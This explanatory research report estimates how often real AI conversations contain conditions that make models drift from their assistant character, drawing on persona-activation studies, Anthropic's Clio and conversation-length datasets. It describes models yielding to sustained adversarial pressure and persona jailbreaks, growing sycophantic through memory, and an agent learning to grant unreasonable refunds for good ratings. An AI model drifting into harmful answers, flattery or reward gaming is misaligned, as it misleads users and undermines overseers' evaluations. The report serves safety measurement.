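# How often real AI conversations contain the conditions that make models drift

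## What triggers drift, and why its frequency matters

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text by training on a large body of writing. Its developer then trains it to play one character, a helpful and harmless assistant. *Drift* is a change in the model's behaviour away from that character. A model that has drifted may confirm a belief it would ordinarily question, answer a request it would ordinarily refuse, or profess devotion to the user. A *drift-triggering condition* is a feature of a conversation that makes drift more likely, such as great length, adversarial pressure (a user who keeps pushing for something the model should not give) or emotional intensity.

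Laboratory experiments can show that a condition causes drift, but not how often people create that condition in real use, because the experimenter chooses the conversations. The share of real conversations in which a condition occurs is called its *base rate*, or prevalence. Multiplying the base rate by the share of those conversations in which the model drifts gives the condition's contribution to drift overall. If a condition occurs in one conversation in a thousand, and the model drifts in a tenth of those, the condition accounts for drift in one of every ten thousand conversations. Anthropic, OpenAI and academic groups have published usage studies that provide some base rates.

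### Drift within a conversation and beyond it

In an ordinary chat service, the model's weights (the numbers set during training) don't change while people use it. Whatever makes the model drift is in the text of the conversation, so the next conversation starts without it. But drift can outlast the conversation that caused it if the system has memory or continual learning. A system with memory stores notes about earlier conversations and adds them to later ones, while a system with continual learning keeps updating the model during use.

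Even a stored profile of the user can shift a model's behaviour. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave models two weeks of real context from 38 users and measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement, including 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The content of the memories seems to matter more than their presence. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), biased memories degraded the instructions that every model tested sent to outside software, while neutral memories had little effect.

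Persistent drift can appear suddenly. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran a simulated customer-service agent with a memory of past cases for 100 rounds, testing it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour held steady until it collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. Models trained on data they had generated themselves instead declined slowly, over 200 training steps.

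It is harder to say how many failures self-modification adds to those an agent would have anyway. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated personal assistants that rewrote their own instructions, memory procedures or tools with assistants that did not. The self-updating agents failed safety checks in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 of 3,435 (24%) for the unchanged ones. The researchers' software kept revising the tasks to find failures, so the results indicate that self-modification increases failures, but not how often ordinary users would encounter them.

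This kind of drift is hard to count because the rewarded refund and the bad refunds after it occur in different conversations, and a tally of single conversations would miss the link between them. It is also hard to test for. Evaluators examine a fixed snapshot, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, and a system that learns while serving users changes after the snapshot is taken. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also raises the possibility that changed goals could spread between copies of a model through a shared memory bank.

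### The Assistant Axis experiment

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of what triggers drift within a conversation. They looked for the assistant character in the activations of three models with public weights (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text.

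The method starts from role-play. The researchers drew up 275 roles, among them consultant, bard and ghost, with five instructions for eliciting each role and 240 questions to put to it, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A second language model judged how fully each answer expressed the role, and the researchers threw out the answers that did not. They then averaged the activations over the remaining answers, mostly using a layer in the middle of the network, so that each role became one vector. They did the same for the model answering as its ordinary self. The axis is a subtraction:

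Assistant Axis = (average activation of the default assistant) − (average of the vectors for fully played roles)

The projection of a reply's activations onto this direction measures how assistant-like the reply is. The researchers also looked for the direction along which the role vectors differ most from one another. It was nearly the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of every model (1 would mean identical directions), so the original direction was not an artefact of the subtraction. Activations along this direction also affect behaviour. Keeping them from falling below a set level in Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training by assigning the model a character) by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

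The researchers used this gauge to track whole conversations in four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk, and philosophical talk about AI. A stronger model played the user. Five invented users with 20 topics each produced 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. When GPT-5 played the user and Qwen the assistant, Qwen moved slightly in coding and writing conversations and stayed within its assistant range, but it moved far towards the other end in therapy-like and philosophical talk. All three assistant models showed this pattern, and it held when Kimi K2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user.

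Lu and colleagues then examined which user messages made models drift. They turned about 15,000 messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict the position of the next reply on the axis. The summaries explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model's position thus depends mostly on what the user has just written. Models drifted when users pressed them to reflect on their own workings, demanded an account of their inner experience, disclosed emotional vulnerability, or asked for writing in a particular voice. They stayed in place when users gave them bounded tasks, asked technical questions or requested edits.

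Distance from the assistant character only partly predicts harm. In a separate test, the researchers opened 2,750 conversations with the model in different roles and followed each opening with 440 harmful questions. The model's position after the first turn correlated moderately with its rate of harmful answers (r between 0.39 and 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

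The study used simulated users and mid-sized models without reasoning training, so the size of the effect in current commercial systems is uncertain. It also fixed the number of conversations at 100 per domain, so it doesn't show how much real traffic resembles therapy and how much resembles coding.

### Length and pressure

The Assistant Axis study is weak evidence that conversation length itself causes drift, because a reply's position on the axis closely follows the latest message. Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested persistence more directly in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. A language model played a user who pursued a fixed harmful aim, either specialised medical advice or information about building weapons, whatever the assistant answered. Three open-weight models played the assistant, each against another copy of itself, and an automated judge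 marked every reply safe or unsafe. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% at the sixth and 15–44% at the fifty-first.

Most of that decline came early. Across the six pairings of model and prompt, scores fell by 39 to 57 percentage points over the first six replies and by only 16 to 23 more over the next 45. Accumulated history may contribute, since the judge rated the simulated user's messages as milder over time while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. But a mild message can still serve a harmful aim. Repetition, length and earlier concessions also increase together in this design, and Salmani and Lewis claim an effect of sustained pressure, not of length alone. The experiment used only two prompts and one judge, so it shows that the decline can happen but provides little evidence of how common it is.

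The evidence from real coding sessions is less clear. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 donated sessions of between 28 and 2,484 user turns, most of them programming work. They copied the state of a session at several checkpoints, asked the model an unrelated question from each copy (what is your favourite programming language?) and compared the answer with one given after meaningless filler of the same length. A model that typically disclaimed having preferences after filler might choose Python after real work. In the longest-studied session, 17 of 23 models shifted by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Across all the sessions, however, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Its overall size also depended on which model scored the answers, and judging models from five families differed even on whether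 the average was above or below zero. The shift varies widely among newer models, from large in Claude Opus 5 to almost none in GPT-6.

This may be compatible with the finding that coding keeps models in character, because Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask the model about itself. Lu and colleagues found that similar questions made models drift. Factual control questions produced almost no shift.

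There is other evidence that drift comes late, but it is hard to apply to other settings. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) covers 449 sessions between older adults and a voice assistant. In the sessions on physical wellness, drift rose from 3% of the assistant's turns at the start to 38% about two thirds of the way through. But the study's definition of drift is based on the assistant's function, boundaries and procedure in a care session. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds, perhaps because a growing conversation outweighs the instructions at its start. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) cites findings that models under sustained pressure often adopt the user's view. Models can also drift with no human present. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026)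 had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns, and each model settled into its own style, whether or not the copies had opposing sides to defend.

On balance, the evidence that pressure and certain kinds of content trigger drift is stronger than the evidence that length does. Length may still matter because longer conversations give triggers more chances to appear. If each turn independently had a 1% chance of containing a triggering message, a 10-turn conversation would contain at least one about 10% of the time, and a 100-turn conversation about 63% of the time.

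### Why rare conditions vanish from a short test

Developers want to find drift before release but cannot wait months for it to appear. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues argue in *Long-term Measurements* (2026) that some effects on users surface only after prolonged use. A *compressed deployment* is a laboratory test that stands in for months of real use with far fewer interactions. The tools for building one are improving. In *E2Sim* (2026), Gong, Yin and colleagues simulated 60 days of a user's everyday life, with changing goals and activities.

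Compression works by leaving conversations out, and the rare ones are the first to go. If a share *p* of real conversations contains some condition, then a random sample of *n* conversations contains on average

expected cases = *n* × *p*

If a condition occurs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, a test of 2,000 conversations will contain on average 2,000 × 0.00076 ≈ 1.5 cases. If the conversations are independent draws, the chance that the test contains no cases is (1 − 0.00076)^2,000, or about 22%. A laboratory would need roughly 3,900 conversations for a 95% chance of at least one case, and more than 130,000 to expect 100 cases. Drift is rarer than the condition that triggers it. If the model drifts in one case out of ten, a test of 2,000 conversations will contain on average 0.15 instances of drift.

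Treating the conversations as independent is generous when 2,000 of them come from only 20 simulated users. If a condition clusters in a few people, the chance of missing it altogether is greater than the 22% that independence implies.

At full scale, the same condition occurs about 760 times in a million conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that responds safely throughout a small beta test, then reveals dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., OpenAI) criticizes most pre-release evaluations for limited coverage and for being unlike real use. One remedy is to deliberately include rare conversations in the test and correct the result with weights, which requires knowing *p*.

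### What a rate is a share of

The *p* in the formula must be a share of whatever *n* counts. Published rates differ in this *unit of count*, which may be messages, turns, conversations, or users active in a week.

Suppose 1,000 people use a service in one week, and each has ten conversations containing ten user messages each. That makes 10,000 conversations and 100,000 messages. A reported acute distress rate of "1 in 1,000" could then mean 100 messages, 10 conversations or one person. A reader can't convert one figure into another without knowing how the cases are spread across conversations and users. If the 100 messages are one person's entire week, the rate is 1 in 1,000 by every unit. If 100 people wrote one such message each, the rate is 1 in 1,000 messages, 1 in 100 conversations and 1 in 10 users.

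In real data, too, drift affects a larger share of sessions than of turns. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, 455 of the assistant's 4,338 turns drifted (10%), and those turns fell in 160 of the 449 sessions (36%).

### Precision and recall

Most of these counts come from a *classifier*, an automated system that labels each message or conversation. It is usually a language model with written instructions. A classifier can flag something harmless or miss a true case. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are true cases, and *recall* is the share of true cases that the classifier flags.

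Das and colleagues built a monitor that checked an agent's written reasoning for signs of a coming safety failure. In a test set of 79 harmful outcomes and 113 safe ones, it flagged 56 of the harmful outcomes and 11 of the safe ones, for a recall of 71% and a precision of 84%.

That precision depends on the share of harmful outcomes in the data, which was two in five in the test set. If a classifier with the same error rates were applied to a million conversations, of which 760 (0.076%) were true cases, it would catch about 540 of them and raise some 97,000 false alarms. Precision would drop to about half of one percent, and anyone who took the flagged share for the prevalence would report 9.8%, nearly 130 times the true figure.

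## Anthropic's Clio: counting conversations without reading them

Many of Anthropic's published figures on how people use its chatbot, Claude, come from a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. A language model answers questions about a sample of conversations, software groups the answers, and researchers see only a description of each group and the number of conversations in it. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), who described the method in *Clio*, wanted to study usage without having staff read private conversations, and to notice kinds of use that nobody had thought to look for. Clio is good at showing which topics are common, but much less suited to measuring how often a rare condition occurs.

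### From conversations to clusters

Clio starts with a random sample, which Tamkin and colleagues drew in two ways. For their survey of general use, they picked one million conversations from eight days in October 2024, giving long and short conversations the same chance of selection. For a comparison of languages, they picked individual replies by Claude and kept the conversations that contained them. This makes a conversation with 100 replies about 100 times as likely to enter the sample as a conversation with one.

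The estimated share of long conversations depends on whether one samples conversations or replies. Suppose 1% of conversations contain 100 replies and the rest contain five. Long conversations would then make up 1% of the total if one sampled conversations, but about 17% if one sampled replies.

Clio then answers a fixed set of questions, which Anthropic calls *facets*, about every conversation in the sample. Ordinary code can answer some, such as how many turns the conversation has. Claude answers the others by choosing from a list, giving a number, or writing a sentence or two. In 2024 a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, did this, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details. Researchers can also begin with a yes-or-no question, known as a screener, and analyse only the conversations that pass it.

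Numbers and choices from a list need only counting, but written answers all differ, so Clio has to group them. It converts each answer into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then sorts the embeddings with a standard method called *k*-means. The software places *k* centres among the embeddings, assigns each answer to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

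total = sum, over all answers, of (distance from the answer to its nearest centre)²

Each of the *k* resulting groups is a *cluster*. A larger *k* gives smaller, more specific clusters. Tamkin and colleagues used values running into the thousands but withheld the exact numbers, because someone operating a network of fake accounts could use them to estimate how much activity would escape notice.

To describe a cluster, a larger model read 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside, then wrote a name and two sentences that distinguished the cluster from its surroundings. Clio also grouped the clusters into broader categories, so an analyst could start with a few dozen headings and work down to individual clusters.

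Clio protects privacy in several steps. It discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. When Tamkin and colleagues tested these steps on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

### What Anthropic validated

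Most of the accuracy tests checked whether Clio correctly identified what a conversation was about. Reviewers at Anthropic compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. They also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered them, then matched each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second artificial set, about harmful subjects such as drug manufacturing, accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which also made the artificial conversations worse.

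These results are good evidence that Clio can rank common topics, but weaker evidence about rare ones, since each artificial topic averaged nearly a thousand conversations. The summary errors are also a problem for studying drift, because they occurred mainly in long conversations that covered several topics. In those conversations, the summary sometimes left out some of the user's requests, typically keeping the more harmful ones.

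In one test that did involve judging harm, Claude rated the same 200 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with those of human reviewers. Rank correlation measures whether two raters put the conversations in the same order, so a model that rated most conversations one point too high could still score well while greatly overstating how many were concerning.

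The 2024 tests did not cover judgements of Claude's behaviour or the user's emotional state. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic warns against citing the published accuracy figures for either. The 94% figure therefore does not apply to identifying drift, which requires judging the model's behaviour, or emotional intensity, which requires judging the user's state.

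### Why rare conditions disappear

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. One reason is Clio's minimum cluster size. Anthropic explains in the launch announcement, *Clio* (2024), that an infrequent topic might be specific to one person, so releasing it could expose them.

Even a condition that exceeds the minimum may not get its own cluster. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, used the tool to sort the requests in 249,834 conversations into 185 clusters, averaging about 1,350 conversations each. A condition present in 0.076% of those conversations, the example rate used earlier, would occur in about 190 of them. Unless their summaries were very alike, *k*-means would probably spread them among larger clusters about other things. Anthropic also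 merges clusters that are too small to release, so a published cluster can combine unrelated activities.

Clio also puts each conversation into only one cluster per facet. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, the chatbot's website, covered more than one topic. Someone might ask for help with a spreadsheet and, forty turns later, describe the end of their marriage. If the summary mentions only the spreadsheet, the distress will not appear in the count of topics.

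Clio's published analyses also treat every conversation separately, and each study in Anthropic's recent programme for outside researchers drew a new sample. Neither can show whether the same user seeks reassurance every night for a month, or track drift that builds up through a system's memory.

Anthropic's safety staff run Clio without the minimum sizes and can trace its results to individual accounts. This is how they found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation in it broke the company's rules. Only a small number of authorised staff can see such results. Anthropic may therefore be able to count some rare conditions that its public figures leave out.

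The public figures are likely to become less detailed. Before releasing data from the outside studies, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. They identified nobody, but distinctive wording let them link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will make it harder to identify users but also harder to see rare conditions.

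### Why a cluster's size is not a base rate

Anthropic's 2026 appendix includes its advice to outside researchers on interpretation, much of which concerns a bias towards finding problems. The instructions for naming clusters slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Favouring recall over precision makes sense for a safety team that would rather investigate a false alarm than miss real abuse, but it is a poor basis for counting.

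Claude adds to the bias when it characterises conversations. Anthropic says it may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy", or a correct answer given without hedging as "overconfidence". Cluster names also tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in the cluster. The size of a "sycophancy" cluster could therefore overstate the rate of sycophancy by including many harmless agreements.

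A related error occurs when Claude has to give an answer for every conversation. If the facet is "what did Claude do wrong?", Claude will name a fault, however small, in every conversation. Anthropic's hypothetical example is a facet about users' attitudes to running. If a user requests book recommendations, Claude might conclude that the user prefers sitting down and so dislikes running. The remedy is to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to have a separate classifier select the relevant conversations first.

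Cluster sizes are also unstable. Claude may describe the same behaviour in different words, which splits it among several clusters. Two runs on the same data also produce different groupings. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring prevalence with classifiers that assign each conversation to one of a fixed set of categories, and using clusters only to explore what each category contains.

Anthropic followed this approach in a study of people seeking personal guidance. It sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and then applied a classifier. If each person contributes one conversation, heavy users no longer dominate the sample, and the result is closer to a share of users than to a share of all conversations.

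Categorical classifiers solve the problem of shifting boundaries. But when a condition is rare, false alarms can still outnumber real cases, so someone has to measure the classifiers' precision and recall on each judgement.

### The complaint about company figures

Outside researchers object that they cannot check company usage data. In Guo, *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Companies also have commercial reasons to say little. Tamkin and colleagues note that usage data could reveal information about a company's customers to its competitors.

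Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which pools conversations that users agreed to share. It contains 24,521 conversations and 85,633 turns from seven existing datasets, covering 5,000 users and 52 models between 2023 and 2025. A filter that kept only work-related use removed 48% of the conversations. In *AI Observatory*, a news brief about the project, Scott describes the wider complaint that usage reports often exclude nearly half of real conversations. This would be a serious omission for research on drift, because a work-only filter discards the therapy-like and intimate conversations in which drift seems most likely.

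Clio's general survey sampled consumer conversations of all kinds. The 2024 Clio paper describes clusters of sexually explicit role-play, so it is an exception to the complaint in *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) that recent company reports never mention erotic content. However, the paper does not give these clusters' share of all conversations, so it cannot supply a base rate.

The Observatory is independent but small. A condition that occurs in 0.076% of conversations would appear about 19 times in its collection, too few for a precise estimate. People who agree to share their conversations may also differ from those who don't.

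### The outside-researcher pilot

Anthropic has since let outside researchers design their own studies of its data. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot with three groups: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, while METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

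Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, confidential company information, accuracy, and details that might help people break its rules. The groups were free to publish unwelcome findings. When Anthropic announced the results in August 2026, Oxford and METR were still completing their papers.

The pilot partly addresses the complaint, because outsiders chose the questions and drew the conclusions. But Anthropic ran the analysis on its own computers and nobody outside the company saw a conversation, so the researchers could not check whether Claude had labelled the conversations correctly. The Imperial College audit tested whether the data exposed users, not whether the labels were right.

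Instead, the groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Shao and colleagues compared their own labels with Claude's on ten WildChat conversations for each facet. The two agreed 56% of the time at first, and the researchers revised the instructions until agreement on those conversations reached 100%. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because they had adjusted the instructions to fit the same conversations they tested on. Even on ten new conversations, a classifier that was right only 74% of the time would label all ten correctly about once in twenty attempts.

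Anthropic found that some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. It removed one Oxford facet because it suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading categories.

In the Stanford study, Anthropic also redacted or removed 1.9% of the open-ended clusters it reviewed, representing 4.28% of conversations. Anthropic says that among clusters describing misuse, it redacted only those that showed how users got around its safeguards. Shao and colleagues instead say it removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking usage policies. Removing whole conversations would affect every percentage in the study, but the counts for fixed categories would still be complete if Anthropic withheld only cluster descriptions.

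Either way, the missing material probably includes adversarial conversations, one of the main conditions this report examines. Shao and colleagues attribute 0.6% of the conversations with some friction between user and model to adversarial intent, or about 0.3% of the whole sample. Redaction affected a much larger share, 4.28%, so the true adversarial rate could be considerably higher.

The pilot covered only people on free and individual paid plans, not business customers or developers who access Claude through their own software. The Claude Code sample was further limited to users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

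Anthropic summarises the Stanford study as finding that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, but the paper's figure is 56% of the conversations that could be assessed. That excludes the 34% of the sample that involved no task with clear stakes, so the share of all conversations is about 37%.

### Length and emotion in the released data

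Anthropic published the aggregate results from all three studies on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models. *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, a blog post by the privacy-software company Captain Compliance, reports that the release has 2,077 rows. In the Stanford data, each record describes a cluster of conversations rather than a single one.

Shao and colleagues report that conversations in those data averaged 6.5 turns when the task was trivial and 12.4 when the stakes were high. This suggests that people talk for longer when more depends on the answer, but the averages don't show how many conversations reach 100 turns. A mean of 12.4 could come from many conversations of about that length, or from mostly short ones and a few with hundreds of turns.

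The Stanford measure closest to emotion is politeness. Claude classified 81.5% of users as blunt, 11.6% as neutral, 5.6% as polite, 0.9% as rude and 0.4% as deferential. The rude category covers dismissive or hostile language towards the AI, so it may capture some anger, but a distressed user can be polite. The category is also so small that most of it could be false positives, since wrongly labelling one conversation in a hundred as rude would produce about as many.

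The Oxford study addresses feelings directly. In its early results, as Anthropic summarises them, users were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. The summary gives no rate for distress or any other emotion, and it does not establish whether Claude's warmth improved users' moods or cheerful users drew warmer replies.

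## How long conversations get

Companies rarely publish more detail about conversation length than an average. Microsoft did publish more once, in February 2023, soon after it opened Bing Chat, its search engine's chatbot, to a limited group of testers. Conversations had no length limit at launch, according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*.

Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. The company's explanations were that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Only the confusion is an effect of length. The copying depends on how the user writes, and Microsoft thought it took so much prompting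 that most people would never see it.

On 17 February, in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day. It said that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft defined a turn as a question and its reply but did not define a message. If messages from both sides count, those conversations had at least 25 turns, and if only the user's count, at least 50. Either way, they were well past the 15 questions at which Microsoft had noticed trouble, so at least 1% of conversations, and probably more, were long enough for trouble.

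The figure comes from an unusual week and an unusual group of testers. They were trying out a novelty, some in two-hour sessions, which probably made their conversations longer than ordinary use would. Later Bing data could not have corrected the figure, because Microsoft capped the number of turns per session. It had raised the cap to ten turns by 8 March, as Digital Trends reported in *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023), and it later tested a cap of 20.

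### Free public chatbots

Most other evidence on length comes from conversations that researchers collected themselves. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website to users who agreed to the collection and release of their chats. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected about a million conversations from some 205,000 IP addresses. The average conversation had 2.5 turns. About 41% had more than one turn, and 3.7% had more than ten.

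Researchers often use WildChat as a stand-in for production traffic, but its conversations are probably shorter. The website required no account, so it suited quick questions better than projects that someone returns to for weeks. Users also knew that strangers might read what they wrote, which gave them a reason to have long personal conversations elsewhere. In addition, the website logged each turn separately. Zhao and colleagues rejoined the turns by matching the text of the earlier conversation, the IP address and browser details, so any failed match would have split one long conversation into two shorter ones.

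Conversations are shorter still, averaging 2.0 turns, in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of one million chats with 25 models from April to August 2023. The website that produced them was also free and required no registration, and its main attraction was comparing models. Users could put the same question to two models side by side, and the researchers published rankings. Someone who has come to compare two answers has little reason to continue after reading them. A related set of 33,000 conversations from the comparison service averaged only 1.2 turns. The larger collection also contains many near-identical prompts, which Zheng and colleagues suspect came from scripts.

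A dataset with few long conversations can still contain a lot of pressure. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026) describes the 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M as evaluation sessions, in which users probe the models and tend to put adversarial and explicit prompts near the start. The dataset is therefore poorly suited to studying pressure that builds up over 50 turns.

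### Shared, donated and paid conversations

Conversations that people choose to publish run longer. For *SHARECHAT* (2025), Yan, Nguyen and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for public links to chats on five commercial services and retrieved 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. These averaged 4.6 turns, nearly twice the WildChat figure, and a few ran to hundreds. Yan and colleagues warn that people share the exchanges they find successful, interesting or novel, so routine requests and failures are probably scarce. This probably raises the average, since people seldom share one-line factual answers.

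The apparent length of these conversations also depends on the counting rule. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used the English part of the same collection to study how users check a chatbot's answers. They counted pairs of a model reply and the user message that followed it, so conversations with only one turn dropped out of the data.

| Service | Turns, mean | Turns, median | Reply pairs, mean | Reply pairs, median |
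|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.28 | 2 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Gemini | 4.92 | 1 | 11.2 | 3 |
| Claude | 4.49 | 2 | not included | not included |
| Grok | 3.69 | 1 | 6.2 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 1.41 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |

The averages are higher for pairs than for turns because the shortest conversations are excluded, even though a conversation normally has one fewer pair than it has turns. Gemini's average more than doubles because at least half of the shared Gemini chats had a single turn. The Claude row covers only 946 conversations, too few to say much about its longest ones.

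Cleaning the data can also remove long conversations. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) examined 87,957 conversations from ShareGPT, an early service for sharing ChatGPT chats. About 65.5% ended within ten messages, or five turns, while some exceeded 700 messages, apparently because users kept the same chat when they changed subject. To make a chart clearer, the researchers then applied a standard rule for discarding outliers, which removed 8,412 conversations, nearly a tenth of the total. All of these must have been long, because the rule's lower limit for length was below zero.

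Donated histories avoid the bias of people picking out their best chats. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories and hand them over. The histories contained 138,231 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, with a mean of 6.0 turns.

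The researchers recruited only donors with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which probably biases length upwards. But heavy use explains only part of the gap. Karnam and colleagues applied the same two conditions to a later, larger release of WildChat and sampled 300 of the 837 users who met them. Those users averaged 2.6 turns per conversation, compared with 1.7 for the whole release and 6.0 for the donors. Something about the free website or its users kept conversations short even among regulars. The donated sample may still lack some of the most intense conversations, since people with distressing histories have good reason not to share them.

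Paying people to chat creates a different distortion. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), Jin, Li and colleagues recruited 1,058 people to complete two everyday tasks of their own choosing with a chatbot, noting their private thoughts as they went. The median conversation had eight messages (which the paper calls "turns"), or about four exchanges, compared with two messages, or one exchange, in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The study's design makes very short conversations less likely because participants had a task to finish, and very long ones less likely because each task had a ten-minute limit.

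Jin and colleagues also measured length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Their conversations mostly contained 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, and some had more than 10,000. By comparison, nearly 60% of WildChat conversations and over 90% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M had fewer than 1,000. Token counts measure how much text the model has to process, but they are a poor measure of how much the user contributed. In ThoughtTrace, the median user message had 13 tokens and the median reply had 561. A model that writes longer answers will therefore raise the token count even if users behave as before.

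Customer service samples depend less on volunteers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,000 real chats from a chatbot that the bank Nubank runs for customers with questions about card delivery. The median chat had three user turns, and the 95th percentile was ten. Of all the chats, 24.3% had a single user turn and 10.6% had eight or more. A narrow purpose and the option of passing a customer to a human keep such chats short.

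The same researchers built simulated customers to test new versions of the chatbot. The median simulated conversation had six user turns, twice the real figure. A quarter of the simulated conversations stopped at eight turns, the maximum. A laboratory that tested only with these customers would see too many medium-length conversations and no long ones.

### Heavy tails and the share of turns

Conversation lengths have a *heavy tail*, meaning that very long conversations are rare but much more common than the average suggests. WildChat conversations average 2.54 turns, with 41% going beyond one turn and 3.7% beyond ten. If every user had the same chance of stopping after each turn, that chance would have to be 1/2.54, or about 39%, to produce the same average. Then 61% of conversations would go beyond one turn, but only 0.7% would go beyond ten, less than a fifth of the actual share.

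Someone who has sent ten messages is more likely to send another than someone who has sent only one. This may be because long conversations draw people in, or because some people and tasks need long conversations from the start. The distribution of lengths is consistent with both explanations.

The median length gives almost no information about the longest conversations. WildChat's median is one turn, and it would still be one turn if every conversation that passed ten turns had gone on to 1,000.

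Long conversations make up a larger share of turns than of conversations, as with Clio's two ways of sampling, and a heavy tail widens the gap. If 1% of conversations have 100 turns and the other 99% have three, the long ones contain about 25% of all turns. If the long ones had 1,000 turns each, they would contain 77%, and the median would still be three.

Karnam and colleagues' figures allow a similar calculation for real users. They report a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 17.8 turns around the mean of 6.0. If one picks a turn at random, instead of a conversation, the average length of the conversation it belongs to is

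mean + (standard deviation)² / mean = 6.0 + 17.8² / 6.0 ≈ 59 turns

Conversations in these histories average six turns, but the average turn belongs to a conversation of about 59 turns. For the larger WildChat release, where conversations have a mean of 1.7 turns and a standard deviation of 3.2, the same formula puts the average turn in a conversation of fewer than eight turns. Conversations in these histories are therefore three to four times as long as WildChat's on average, but the conversation containing the average turn is almost eight times as long. An estimate from WildChat of how often a model replies deep inside a long conversation will be further off than the difference in average length suggests.

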